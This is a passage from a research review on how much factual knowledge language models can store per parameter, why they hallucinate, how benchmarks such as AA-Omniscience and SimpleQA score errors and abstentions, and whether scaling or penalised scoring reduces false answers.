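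Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, trained models on sequences of 64 random tokens from a vocabulary of 2,048, each containing 704 bits. They measured how much a model had stored by how much it would help to compress the data. As they enlarged the dataset, the amount stored rose and then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. Training with 32-bit instead of 16-bit numbers raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter.

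Two studies from 2026 found lower values. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) reports about 0.8 bits per parameter. Nguyen, Norman and Reddy (2026), in *Meta-memorization and memorization scaling laws in transformers*, obtained 0.5 to 1 bit with 100,000 random binary sequences, some of which appeared far more often than others. Given their settings, the rarest sequence would have appeared only about 42 times while a 12-layer model trained, so too few repetitions may explain part of the difference.

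In *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?*, Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (2026) found that the number of facts a model can learn grows exponentially with its width, which seems at first to contradict all of these estimates. They looked for the smallest model that could learn every fact in a random set, each in the form "Paris, capital of, France". They suggest that language models may hold far more knowledge than earlier work indicated.

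The largest set Basareh and colleagues used had 49,920 facts with 16,640 possible answers. Storing it takes about 14 bits per fact, or 700,000 bits in total. The smallest successful model had 4,617 parameters outside its embedding table, which has a row of numbers for each entity. Even at 32 bits each, those parameters could hold only about 148,000 bits. Most of the information must therefore be in the embedding table, which grows with the number of entities and accounted for 99% of all parameters. When Basareh and colleagues counted every parameter, they got just over 2 bits per parameter, which agrees with Allen-Zhu and Li.

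| Study | Training data | Bits per parameter |
|---|---|---:|
| Morris and colleagues | random token sequences | 3.6 |
| Basareh and colleagues | random facts, six largest sets | 2.04–2.19 |
| Allen-Zhu and Li | invented biographies, 1,000 exposures | 2 |
| Allen-Zhu and Li | invented biographies, 100 exposures | 1 |
| *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* | random data | 0.78–0.83 |
| Nguyen and colleagues | random binary sequences, unequal frequencies | 0.5–1 |

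### From facts to parameters

These figures make it possible to estimate how large a model must be to hold a given set of facts:

parameters ≥ number of facts × bits per fact / bits per parameter.

Suppose a model had to know the birthday of everyone alive, about eight billion people, and each person had a unique name. Storing a date within the past hundred years takes 15.2 bits, so storing all the birthdays takes about 121 billion bits. A model that stores 2 bits per parameter would need 61 billion parameters, slightly fewer than the largest Llama 2 model has. At 1 bit per parameter, it would need 121 billion.

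The model would have no room left for grammar or anything else. It would also have to be trained on each birthday about 1,000 times. At ten tokens per mention, that is 80 trillion tokens, several times as many as current training sets contain. For obscure facts, the amount of available text may therefore be a tighter limit than the number of parameters.

Facts that follow from other facts take less space. Basareh and colleagues found that a smaller model was enough when the relations in their data were symmetric, as when two people are siblings.

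The formula is much harder to apply to real knowledge, because nobody knows how many bits real knowledge contains. Allen-Zhu and Li estimate that English Wikipedia and all English textbooks together contain fewer than 14 billion bits of knowledge, or less than 0.7 bits per word, which would fit into a model with 7 billion parameters. Basareh and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate by Lu and colleagues that memorising Wikidata, a large public database of facts, would take about 1,000 billion parameters. They object that Lu and colleagues took their measurements after only 50 to 200 passes through the data, although accuracy kept improving up to about 1,000 passes.

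### Why a model short of memory accepts falsehoods

Lack of space explains why a model cannot recall a fact, but not why it confidently states a false one. *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality* (Guo and Li, 2026) offers an explanation. In its setting, a model receives a statement and outputs its confidence, between 0 and 1, that the statement is one of *n* known facts. The facts are random and make up a tiny fraction of all plausible statements. The training data contains every fact and no errors, so the model's mistakes cannot come from gaps or errors in the data.

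Suppose the facts are 10,000 valid identity numbers with 13 digits each. Storing the list exactly takes about 31 bits per number, but the model has only 5. It can instead store a kind of compressed list called a filter. Every valid number passes the filter, but each invalid number also has a 1 in 32 chance of passing.

Guo and Li prove that the minimum memory, when facts are very rare among plausible statements, is about

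*n* × Σ *P*(*x*) log₂(*P*(*x*)/*Q*(*x*))

bits, where *P*(*x*) is the share of facts that receive confidence *x*, and *Q*(*x*) is the share of falsehoods that do. The sum is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ. If all facts receive a confidence of 0.9, and so does a share *q* of the falsehoods, the sum is log₂(1/*q*). With *b* bits per fact, *q* is therefore 2⁻ᵇ, or 1/32 for 5 bits and 1/1,024 for 10.

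Guo and Li show that a model short of memory has only one way to minimize logarithmic loss, which is −ln *x* for a fact and −ln(1 − *x*) for a falsehood, where *x* is the model's confidence. It must give all facts the same high confidence, give some falsehoods exactly that confidence too, and give the remaining falsehoods zero confidence. A model that instead forgot some facts or became less sure of everything would have a higher loss with the same memory.

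In the identity-number example, using the filter with a confidence of 0.9 gives an average loss of 0.11 on valid numbers and 0.07 on invalid ones. With the same memory, a model could instead store about 15% of the valid numbers exactly and give all other numbers the same low confidence. If its average loss on invalid numbers were also 0.07, its average loss on valid ones would be about 2.3, compared with 0.11 for the filter.

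In the optimal solution, no confidence threshold can separate the accepted falsehoods from the facts. A model that gives only yes-or-no verdicts can accept fewer falsehoods by also rejecting some facts. With 5 bits per fact, rejecting half of the valid numbers lowers the share of invalid numbers it accepts from 1 in 32 to about 1 in 4,000. To recognise any facts without accepting a single falsehood, a model needs more memory per fact as the number of plausible statements grows.

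The theorem also fits the birthday calculation. With 5 bits per birthday, more than 1,100 wrong dates for each person would pass the check along with the right one. Reducing this to about one wrong date takes 15 bits, as many as storing the birthday itself.

Guo and Li tested the theory by training very small transformers to recognise 15,145 random strings. The models gave many false strings confidence scores in the same high range as the true ones. Their scores required about 12% more information than the theoretical minimum for their level of error. When the researchers gave more weight to recognising true strings, the models accepted far more false ones. When they gave true strings little weight, the scores spread out instead of forming the two sharp peaks that the theory predicts.

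They also trained a small set of extra parameters for the existing language model Qwen3.5-2B to recognise 10,000 identity numbers or real book numbers (ISBNs). The scores required 14–22% more information than the minimum. The model's earlier training made it learn faster but did not noticeably reduce this excess.

These experiments are good evidence that networks trained to recognise facts make the predicted kind of error. They are weaker evidence about chatbots, because the models learned from statements labelled true or false, and ordinary training text has no such labels.

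### Training models on a knowledge graph

In *Training Language Models on the Knowledge Graph*, Hron, Culp and colleagues (2024) studied models that produce answers instead of judging statements. They used Google's Knowledge Graph, a database in which each fact has three parts, such as an album, the relation "has track" and the name of a song. They trained models from scratch on these facts, then gave them the first two parts of a fact and had them complete the third. An answer counted as a hallucination if it matched none of the answers in the training data for those two parts.

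The five model sizes ranged from 3.15 million to 1.61 billion parameters, excluding embeddings. The smallest dataset had 6.5 million facts, and the larger ones had about ten times and almost a hundred times as many. Each fact appeared once per pass through the data, and training ran for up to 200 passes on the smallest dataset but no more than two on the largest.

For a given dataset, larger models that trained for longer generally made fewer errors. Models took at least 20 passes over the data to come close to the lowest error rate possible for their size. With the same model size and number of passes, more data led to more errors because each extra fact had to be memorised, whereas extra data in ordinary text often repeats facts.

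On the smallest dataset, the largest model still gave wrong answers to about 5% of questions whose answers it had seen in training. Reaching this rate required a model about ten times as large as a widely used rule by Hoffmann and colleagues recommends for that amount of text, and so about ten times as much computation. On facts missing from the training data, every model was wrong at least half the time, and long training eventually raised this error rate.

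Lack of space probably does not explain the last 5%. At 2 bits per parameter, the smallest model had room for only about 1 bit per fact, so it had to make many errors. The largest had room for almost 500 bits per fact, far more than a date or a song title needs. Much of the remaining error came from choosing answers at random. When the model always picked the most likely next token instead, the error rate fell to about 1.5%. However, it then gave fewer of the correct answers to questions with several, such as who wrote a paper.

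Hron and colleagues also trained detectors to recognise the models' wrong answers, and found that detection became worse as models grew. They measured this with a score that combines precision, the share of flagged answers that are wrong, and recall, the share of wrong answers that the detector flags. The detectors were more accurate on larger models, but accuracy is misleading when errors are rare. If only 5% of answers are wrong, a detector that flags nothing is 95% accurate.

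Hron and colleagues conclude that the errors of larger models are harder to detect. They state that their score does not depend on how common errors are, but it does. Suppose a detector catches 80% of errors and raises a false alarm on 5% of correct answers. If half of all answers are wrong, 94% of its alarms flag real errors. If 5% are wrong, only 46% do, although the detector is just as good at telling right answers from wrong ones. Hron and colleagues acknowledge elsewhere that the different error rates strongly affected their detectors. Their result shows that alarms become less reliable as errors become rarer, but not that the errors become harder to tell from correct answers.

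### What later studies add

Training can bring the error rate below 5%. Basareh and colleagues trained models until they recalled every fact, though they used far fewer facts and up to 40,000 passes through the data.

Nguyen and colleagues help explain why larger models do better after the same number of passes. Their larger models needed fewer repetitions to memorise a sequence, even though the sequences were random, with no pattern to exploit. Models that had memorised one set also learned a second set faster, and the largest one-layer model memorised some new sequences after seeing them once. But learning the second set made the one-layer models forget the first, so faster learning did not give them room for both.

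Work on released models also supports a link between size and factual recall. Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, asked models for scholarly references and checked whether the references existed. Across 16 models with 1 billion to 405 billion parameters, model size and the number of publications on a topic together explained 60% of the variation in accuracy. Within a single family of models, these two factors explained 74–94%.

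*Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) compared 93 models of known size on factual questions, many of them obscure. Accuracy rose by a roughly constant amount with each tenfold increase in parameters. Newer models were not significantly better than older ones of the same size, although the data do not rule out a gain of up to four percentage points a year. This suggests that better training methods do little to reduce the space that arbitrary facts require. However, Li removed questions that a more capable reference model got wrong and a less capable one got right, which probably exaggerates the effect of size.

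## Measured error rates as models have grown

Controlled experiments can vary a model's size while holding everything else fixed, but they use small models and often artificial facts. For the models that people use, most of the evidence comes from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with known answers. Benchmarks of factual knowledge can rank the same two models in opposite orders because they score answers such as "I don't know" differently.

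### How benchmarks score an answer

Suppose an older and a newer model each answer the same 100 questions.

| | Older model | Newer model |
|---|---:|---:|
| Right | 40 | 65 |
| Wrong | 30 | 28 |
| "I don't know" | 30 | 7 |
| Accuracy (right, out of all questions) | 40% | 65% |
| Error rate (wrong, out of all questions) | 30% | 28% |
| Wrong, out of questions attempted | 43% | 30% |
| Wrong, out of responses that were not right | 50% | 80% |

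The newer model answers many more questions correctly and makes slightly fewer mistakes. Yet the "hallucination rate" in the last row rises from 50% to 80%, because the newer model rarely abstains when it lacks the answer. Either the 25-point rise in accuracy or the 30-point rise in the hallucination rate would make a truthful headline.

The last row shows the hallucination rate used in AA-Omniscience, a benchmark from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) introduced the benchmark with 6,000 questions on 42 topics, drawn from academic and industry sources. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, the current version, 1.1, has 3,000 questions and gives models no tools. Another language model grades each response as correct, incorrect, partial or not attempted. Besides accuracy and the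 hallucination rate, the benchmark has a net score, the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of incorrect ones. The older model in the table would score 10 and the newer one 37.

SimpleQA Verified, which Google developed from an earlier OpenAI test, has 1,000 short questions on subjects such as politics, science and sport. Google's score is the harmonic mean of accuracy and the share of attempted questions that the model gets right, which is 47% for the older model and 67% for the newer one. The research organisation Epoch AI runs the same questions but reports plain accuracy, which its *SimpleQA Verified* describes as easier to interpret.

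Plain accuracy depends on whether a model guesses or declines to answer. When Epoch AI gave models only the questions, Claude Haiku 4.5 declined to answer 82% of them and Claude Sonnet 4.5 declined 64%, compared with 2% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. In August 2026, Epoch AI therefore began telling models that the test was a guessing game with no penalty for wrong answers. Among the models it retested, the average share of declined questions fell from 15% to under 1%. The new scores measure models' knowledge better, but they are a worse guide to how often models would mislead a user who had not asked them to guess.

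### The leading models of late 2026

Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* gives the highest net score, 54, to Google's Gemini 4 Carbon. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 follows with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46. Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy, at 68%. Google's Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest hallucination rate, at 4%, followed by Gemini 4 Carbon at 11%.

Subtracting the net score from the accuracy gives the share of all questions that a model got wrong. Carbon's accuracy and share of wrong answers are both calculated from its net score and hallucination rate. The table includes earlier models tested on version 1 of the test. All figures are approximate because the published ones are rounded.

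| Model | Version | Right | Wrong | Neither | Hallucination rate |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 1 | 56% | 40% | 4% | 91% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 1 | 55% | 22% | 23% | 49% |
| GPT-5.5 | 1 | 57% | 37% | 6% | 86% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1 | 67% | 24% | 9% | 73% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1.1 | 68% | 22% | 10% | 69% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 1.1 | 59% | 5% | 37% | 11% |

Fable 5.1 gives more right answers than Carbon, but nearly five times as many wrong ones. Which model is better depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. Argon has a lower hallucination rate than Carbon, but its net score isn't among the top three, so it answered at most about half of the questions correctly.

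OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led version 1 with a net score of 44, one point ahead of Fable 5.1, according to Artificial Analysis. GPT-6 Astra's accuracy was not among the top three, so it was at most 65%, and the model was wrong on at most about 21% of questions. By the same reasoning, Opus 5.5 was wrong on at most about 18% of questions in version 1.1.

Small differences between these models' scores mean little. With 3,000 questions, the net score of a model like Fable 5.1 has a margin of error of about three points either way, so its two-point gap behind Opus 5.5 could be due to the choice of questions.

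Scores from different versions of a benchmark are not comparable. Artificial Analysis removed questions that had become too easy and added new ones, which lowered most models' scores. A benchmark that regularly drops its easiest questions can show a steady error rate for years while models improve.

### Results with search

None of the AA-Omniscience figures involve web search. Google DeepMind's FACTS benchmark separately tests how well models answer from memory and with a search tool. Hacks/Hackers' *Google's New Benchmark Reveals Wide Gaps in AI Factual Accuracy* gives the accuracy of three models current in December 2025.

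| Model | From memory | With search |
|---|---:|---:|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 76.4% | 83.8% |
| GPT-5 | 55.8% | 77.7% |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 30.6% | 73.2% |

The models' scores are 46 points apart when they answer from memory but only 11 points apart when they can search. The two parts contain different questions, so the difference between the columns is not due only to search. Claude's low score from memory probably also reflects a tendency to decline to answer, as with the two Claude models that Epoch AI tested.

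Gemini 3 Pro's overall score of 68.8% is the average of four parts, including an image test on which the model scored only 46.1%, and a response can fall short of "accurate" without stating anything false. The score therefore doesn't establish Hacks/Hackers' inference that even the best model gets facts wrong about a third of the time.

Google DeepMind (2025) reports that Gemini 3 Pro's error rate was 55% lower than Gemini 2.5 Pro's when the models could use search and 35% lower when they answered from memory. Accuracy on SimpleQA Verified rose from 54.5% to 72.1%.

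### Separating size from training

These comparisons don't isolate the effect of size, because developers also change the training data and methods and seldom publish parameter counts. Grok 4 had the highest accuracy on AA-Omniscience in November 2025, and Artificial Analysis (2025) suggested that its size might be the reason, since Elon Musk had said it had 3 trillion parameters. But nobody outside the other companies knew how large their models were.

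Families of models trained in the same way provide much better evidence. Hron and colleagues used such models in their experiments, and the families of released models that Smith and colleagues compared nearly meet this condition. In both studies, larger models recalled more. Artificial Analysis plots the scores of open models against their total parameter counts, but these models come from many developers, who used different data and methods. The total can also mislead because some models use only a fraction of their parameters for each token.

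A model can have a low hallucination rate while knowing very little. On version 1 of AA-Omniscience, Artificial Analysis found the lowest rate, 1%, in MiniCPM5-1B, a model with about a billion parameters. If such a model answered 5% of questions correctly, it would be wrong on about 1% and give no full answer to the other 94%. Similarly, when the benchmark launched, Claude 4.5 Haiku, from Anthropic's line of small models, had the lowest rate, at 28%.

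Errors also fell without a gain in measured knowledge from Gemini 3 Pro to Gemini 3.1 Pro. Artificial Analysis measured accuracies of 56% and 55%, but net scores (correct minus wrong answers) of 16 and 33, so wrong answers fell from about 40% of all questions to 22%. The most likely explanation is that Google trained the newer model to guess less often.

GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025, is the best-known attempt to improve a model mainly by making it larger. OpenAI reported that it answered 62.5% of SimpleQA questions correctly and 37.1% wrongly, compared with 38.2% and 61.8% for GPT-4o. The error rate fell almost entirely because GPT-4.5 answered more questions correctly, not because it abstained more often. However, SimpleQA's questions were selected to be difficult for GPT-4, which may have put the closely related GPT-4o at a disadvantage.

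OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini followed two months later. These models learned through reinforcement learning to reason at length before answering. On PersonQA, OpenAI's test of facts about public figures, its system card gave these results:

| Model | Accuracy | Hallucination rate |
|---|---:|---:|
| o1 | 47% | 16% |
| o3 | 59% | 33% |
| o4-mini | 36% | 48% |

Here the hallucination rate appears to be a share of all questions, unlike in AA-Omniscience. The newer o3 gave more right answers than o1 but twice as many wrong ones, and OpenAI attributed both to o3 making more claims overall. OpenAI expected the smaller o4-mini to do worse because small models know less about the world. Size therefore explains at least part of the difference between o3 and o4-mini, while the difference between o1 and o3 seems to come mostly from behaviour. OpenAI hasn't published the size of any of the three models, so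 neither comparison isolates the effect of size.

### The argument that scaling is too slow

Even if larger models make fewer errors, the improvement may cost too much. Coveney and Succi (2025), in *The wall confronting large language models*, argue that scaling cannot make language models reliable enough for science "by any reasonable measure". They start from measurements by OpenAI researchers in 2020, which found that a model's loss falls as a power of its resources:

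loss ∝ *N*⁻ᵅ,

where *N* is the number of parameters, the amount of data or the amount of computation. The exponent *α* is different for each.

| Resource | *α* | Loss after a tenfold increase | Increase needed to halve the loss | Increase needed to cut it tenfold |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Parameters | 0.075 | 84% of before | 10,000 times | 2 × 10¹³ times |
| Data | 0.095 | 80% of before | 1,500 times | 3 × 10¹⁰ times |
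| Computation | 0.05 | 89% of before | 1 million times | 10²⁰ times |

They compare this with Monte Carlo simulation, which estimates a quantity from random samples. Its error falls with an exponent of 0.5, so four times as many samples halve the error. They grant that language models do far better than a simulation on a regular grid would in so many dimensions. But they conclude that the models' exponents are too small for practical gains in accuracy, and cite GPT-4.5 as an example of diminishing returns. It cost 15 to 30 times as much to use as GPT-4o, yet in their view brought no substantial progress in mathematics and science.

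The arithmetic is right, but the inference from loss to errors is weak. Coveney and Succi themselves warn that the loss is not an ordinary approximation error and that a lower loss does not necessarily mean better predictions.

A 1,000-token biography might mention one birthday. If a model raises the probability of the right date from 1% to 99%, it goes from almost always getting the birthday wrong to almost always getting it right. Its loss on that date falls by ln 99, or about 4.6. Averaged over the whole text, the loss falls by only 0.0046, or about 0.2% for a model with an average loss of 2.2.

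Measured errors have also fallen faster than the exponents would suggest if errors were proportional to loss. Between Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro, the share of SimpleQA Verified questions the model failed to answer correctly fell from 45.5% to 27.9%. The exponent in the table implies that reducing the loss by the same proportion would take about 18,000 times as much computation, and Google surely did not increase its computation that much within one generation. The drop shows that the loss exponent is a poor predictor of factual errors. Better data and training methods may account for much of it, so it isn't evidence that scaling alone reduces errors quickly.

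The exponents are small partly because the formula lets the loss fall all the way to zero. No model can predict every word of a text, since writers have a choice of words. The Chinchilla scaling law, a later formula, includes a minimum *E* for this unpredictable part:

loss = *A*/*N*ᵅ + *B*/*D*ᵝ + *E*,

where *N* is the number of parameters and *D* the number of training tokens. Majumdar (2026), in *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models*, cites corrected estimates of 0.348 for *α* and 0.366 for *β*. With these exponents, about seven times as many parameters and seven times as much data are enough to halve the part of the loss that scaling can reduce. If the total loss is 2.2 and *E* is 1.8, this lowers the total only to 2.0, or by 9%. The same improvement looks small next to the total loss and large next to the part that can change.

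This objection weakens Coveney and Succi's numbers, but not their broader point about the resources required. By the Chinchilla estimates, cutting the reducible part of the loss tenfold would take roughly 750 times as many parameters and 540 times as much data. The singleton share also declines slowly, which is an independent reason to expect that progress on obscure facts will take a lot of resources.

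Some evidence also suggests that larger models are better calibrated, meaning that their confidence more closely matches their accuracy. *The Origins of Stochasticity* (2026) compared models of different sizes and found that larger ones had less uncertainty in their output, which the paper interprets as better calibration. But this finding is reassuring only to the extent that the larger models' accuracy rose along with their confidence. If two models are both wrong on 40% of questions, the one that is 99% sure of every answer is worse calibrated than the one that is 60% sure.

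### A ceiling that depends on the task

Majumdar argues that every task has a maximum reliability that no model can exceed, however large. Let *X* be the prompt and *Y* the desired output. The entropy *H*(*Y*) is the average number of bits needed to specify the output, and *I*(*X*;*Y*) is the number of those bits that the prompt supplies. The reliability ceiling is

*R*\* = *I*(*X*;*Y*)/*H*(*Y*).

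The proof uses the data processing inequality, a standard theorem that processing a message cannot add information about its source. A model that receives only the prompt therefore cannot produce more information about the desired output than the prompt contains.

Suppose a task has 1,024 equally likely answers, and specifying one takes 10 bits. Each prompt narrows them down to two, perhaps because two people share the name in the question. The prompt then supplies 9 of the 10 bits, which makes the ceiling 0.9. But any model still has to choose between two equally likely answers, so the minimum error rate is 50%, not 10%.

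The gap below 1 has two parts, one resolvable and one subjective. Extra context can close the resolvable part, for example by making clear which of the two people the user means. The subjective part remains because some questions, such as which ending is best for a poem, have no correct answer. Majumdar classes the gap on factual questions as entirely resolvable, with retrieval as one way to close it, so the theorem does not imply that factual errors are permanent.

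The ceiling may not limit answers to clear factual questions. If a question identifies one person and asks for their birthday, the right answer is already determined, so the ceiling is 1 by the formal definition. The paper counts missing world knowledge as part of the gap, but a model can learn that knowledge in training. The amount of data and the model's capacity limit how much it can learn, and the ceiling measures neither.

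Majumdar compared the best scores on different kinds of benchmarks. On most writing tests, the leading models had nearly equal scores well below the maximum, while on mathematics tests with similarly close scores, the leaders were nearly perfect. Scores on SimpleQA were high and more spread out, but scores on two sets of more ambiguous questions levelled off well below 100%. This pattern fits the theory, but it could also have other causes, such as errors in an answer key, which would hold all models below 100%.

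Another theorem concerns long outputs. If each token has at least a probability *ε* of making the output unacceptable, and later tokens cannot correct it, an output of *L* tokens is acceptable with a probability of at most e^(−*εL*). For *ε* = 0.1%, that limit is 37% after 1,000 tokens and 0.7% after 5,000. But the theorem assumes this minimum error probability without proving that models have one, and a short factual answer has too few tokens for such errors to accumulate much.

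Majumdar also derives a scaling law in which only the scarcer resource matters:

loss = max(*A*/*N*ᵅ, *B*/*D*ᵝ) + *H*(*Y*|*X*).

The last term is the uncertainty that remains once the prompt is known. Suppose the parameter term is 0.1 and the data term is 0.3. A larger model would then bring no improvement until there is more data, a prediction that can be tested. Under the Chinchilla law, which adds the two terms, doubling the parameters would still lower the loss by about 0.02.

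The derivation relies on strong assumptions about how patterns in text are distributed, including that the strength of the *k*-th most important pattern falls as *k*^(−*ν*). Majumdar says the measured exponents fit a "moderately large" *ν*. Under his assumption that the architecture adds no overhead, they imply a *ν* of about 19, which would make the second most important pattern more than 500,000 times weaker than the first. That is hard to believe of language, although small changes in the measured exponents would change *ν* greatly. The law's general form is therefore more credible than its explanation of the exponents.

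### Forecasts about hallucination

In June 2023, Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind who then ran the start-up Inflection AI, predicted that hallucinations would be largely eliminated by 2025. He didn't specify how to measure this, but the prediction was wrong for difficult questions. In November 2025, Artificial Analysis found that GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had hallucination rates more than three times Claude 4.5 Haiku's 28%. Both therefore gave wrong answers to over 84% of the questions they failed to answer correctly. Gemini 3 Pro, released that month, answered about 40% of all questions wrongly.

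These benchmarks use deliberately hard questions, and a typical user would see fewer errors. Gemini 4 Argon's rate of 4% in late 2026 is also much closer to what Suleyman predicted. But Argon achieves it partly by leaving many questions unanswered, and other leading models still answer about a fifth of the questions incorrectly.

Two forecasts about scaling have not been settled. Coveney and Succi expect that scaling will not make language models reliable enough for scientific work at any practical cost. Majumdar expects almost no benefit from making models much larger without a matching increase in data. Neither forecast has a deadline, and Coveney and Succi do not name an error rate that would prove them wrong.

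### Benchmarks and a theorem about all inputs

A benchmark can estimate a model's error rate on similar questions, but it cannot confirm or refute Theorem 3 of Xu and colleagues. Suppose a model answered all 3,000 questions in AA-Omniscience correctly, and the questions were a random sample of what people ask. We could then be 95% confident that its error rate on such questions was below 0.1%. The theorem would still hold, because it requires only one error, on a ground truth constructed for that model.

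A high error rate does not support the theorem either. Majumdar notes that such proofs show that failure must occur, but not how often to expect it on a given task. Fable 5.1 gets 22% of questions wrong, probably because it never learned some facts, could not recall others, and tends to guess.

Benchmarks can, however, test the claim that "no scale can overcome hallucination" if it means that error rates cannot fall as models grow. The experiments within model families contradict that reading. The claim could also mean that errors will never reach exactly zero on all possible questions, which no finite test could contradict.

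Testing the running-time argument would take a different kind of benchmark. Researchers would need a task that provably takes exponential time even when the answer is short, such as deciding whether statements in Presburger arithmetic are true. They would then have to measure how errors rise as the inputs get longer and rule out other causes, such as small slips.

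## Declining to answer and consulting outside sources

A model that replies "I don't know" to every question never states a falsehood, whatever its size. Under Xu and colleagues' definition, it still hallucinates, because each input has only one correct output and "I don't know" is rarely that output. In a later remark, though, they write that a model that never answers never hallucinates. They restrict their conclusion to "useful" models, which may refuse any number of questions but eventually answer one that was not in their training data. The diagonal argument then applies, because the correct output can be defined to differ from that answer.

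Kalai and colleagues describe a simple model that is an exception to this conclusion in practice. It combines a database of questions and answers with a calculator, so it can give the chemical symbol for gold and work out 3 + 8, and it answers "I don't know" to everything else. If the sum was not in its training data, its answer is wrong under some possible ground truth, but only one in which 3 + 8 is not 11. Under ordinary arithmetic, the model makes no false statements. They conclude that hallucinations are inevitable only for base models, and even then as a result of calibration. They also call it a misconception that only larger models can avoid hallucinating.

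### Why models guess

Adding "I don't know" to a base model's training text is not enough to teach it to abstain, as Kalai and colleagues show by extending the singleton bound to such text. Suppose that 40% of the passages asking for an obscure person's birthday end in "I don't know" and the rest in a date. A calibrated model reproduces these proportions, so for a person it has never seen, it gives a date 60% of the time, and that date is nearly always wrong.

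Later training could correct this, but Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests discourage it. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so guessing has a higher expected score than abstaining whenever the guess has any chance of being right. On 1,000 questions about unknown birthdays, random guessing earns about 2.7 points on average and gives about 997 false dates. Of ten influential benchmarks they examined, nine gave essentially no credit for abstaining. The tenth, WildBench, may score "I don't know" below a fair answer that contains hallucinations.

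They also repeated the SimpleQA comparison of o4-mini with GPT-5-mini, OpenAI's newer small model. GPT-5-mini answered 16.0% of questions correctly and 20.8% wrongly, while o4-mini answered 20.6% correctly and 76.8% wrongly. When both models were prompted to make their best guess, GPT-5-mini's accuracy rose to 21.8% and o4-mini's was 20.2%. GPT-5-mini had therefore looked less knowledgeable only because it abstained more.

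This shows that accuracy scores favour guessing, but it does not show how much of today's hallucination they cause. Kalai and colleagues reason that developers choose data, designs and training methods partly by these scores. That is plausible, but their experiments compare ways of scoring finished models and do not train any models under different scoring rules.

In *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) looked for another part of the explanation inside ten models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. Before a model wrote its first token, they compared its scores for the most likely token to begin an answer and the most likely token to begin a refusal. On average, the answer token scored higher for 27% of unanswerable questions, ranging from 11% to 41% across models.

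The difference between the two scores still partly distinguished answerable from unanswerable questions. In a random pair with one of each, it was larger for the answerable question about 81% of the time. The parts of the networks that favoured answering acted in earlier layers than the parts that favoured abstaining, which were often too weak to reverse the outcome. A small classifier using the activity of these parts chose correctly between answering and abstaining 12.2 percentage points more often than the models' own scores did.

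Models can therefore avoid some false answers without being larger or learning more facts. However, the test questions either had no definite answer or lacked text needed to answer them. The study does not show that models can detect all the gaps in their knowledge, such as an obscure person's birthday, which has a definite answer that the model may never have learned.

### When a guess is worth the risk

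A penalty for wrong answers changes the best strategy. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0 and a wrong answer costs *L* points. If a model's answer has a probability *p* of being right, its expected score is

*p* − *L*(1 − *p*).

This is above zero when *p* > *L*/(1 + *L*), which is the confidence threshold.

| Penalty for a wrong answer | Answer if the chance of being right exceeds |
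|---:|---:|
| 0 | 0% |
| 1 | 50% |
| 3 | 75% |
| 9 | 90% |

A model that gives a date a 60% chance of being right should state it if the penalty for a wrong answer is 1 point, because it would gain 0.2 points on average. If the penalty is 3, it would lose 0.6 points on average and should abstain. The 2025 preprint by Kalai and colleagues mistakenly pairs a 75% confidence threshold with a penalty of 2, which corresponds to a threshold of 67%. The version that *Nature* published in April 2026 gives the correct penalty of 3.

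If a model's confidence is accurate and it answers only when it is more than 90% confident, fewer than one in ten of its answers will be wrong on average. This holds for a small model as well as a large one, though the small one will decline to answer more often.

The penalty should depend on the harm a wrong answer does, which differs between uses. Kalai and colleagues therefore propose "open rubrics", which state the penalty in the question itself. The net score of AA-Omniscience corresponds to a penalty of 1. At that penalty, GPT-5-mini and o4-mini would both have scored below zero on SimpleQA, which is worse than if they had never answered.

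To see which scoring rules reward caution, Kalai and colleagues had four models answer every SimpleQA question twice. Each model then judged whether its two answers agreed, and the system abstained if they did not. The table gives the results for prompts that did not mention a penalty. The shares of wrong answers are calculated from the published scores.

| Model | Right, without check | Wrong, without check | Right, with check | Wrong, with check |
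|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 28% | 61% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 44% | 42% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 47% | 36% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 30% | 34% | 20% |

The check removed between a third and two-thirds of the wrong answers, but it also lowered every model's accuracy. A leaderboard based on accuracy would therefore rank the safer system lower. When the prompt stated a penalty for errors, the system with the check scored higher for all four models. It also scored higher when the prompt stated that errors carried no penalty, but in that case the researchers had the model pick the better of its two answers instead of abstaining, so that result applies to a different method.

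Stating the penalty made the models abstain more, but not enough. With penalties of 3 and 9, all four models scored below zero without the check, which means they were overconfident.

### Why self-checking cannot remove every error

The consistency check uses only the model itself. Xu and colleagues address such methods in Corollary 1, which states that no computable model can prevent itself from hallucinating. If a model could correct all its own errors on every truth, the model and its correction procedure would together form a computable model that contradicts Theorem 3. They apply this result to prompts that ask a model to reason step by step or verify its answers.

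The corollary rules out perfect correction, but it sets no lower limit on the error rate, so it is compatible with the large reductions in the table. It also uses the definition that counts "I don't know" as a mismatch. The memoriser that abstains on unfamiliar prompts shows that a model can avoid every falsehood if it may leave questions unanswered. It is not yet settled how many questions a model must leave unanswered to do this.

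### What an abstaining model cannot cover

*Hallucination, abstention, and computable inseparability*, an April 2026 paper by Takuma Imamura, addresses this for yes-or-no questions. Let *A* and *B* be sets of numbers with no members in common. A set *S* separates them if it contains everything in *A* and nothing in *B*. *A* and *B* are computably inseparable if no program that always stops can decide membership in any such *S*.

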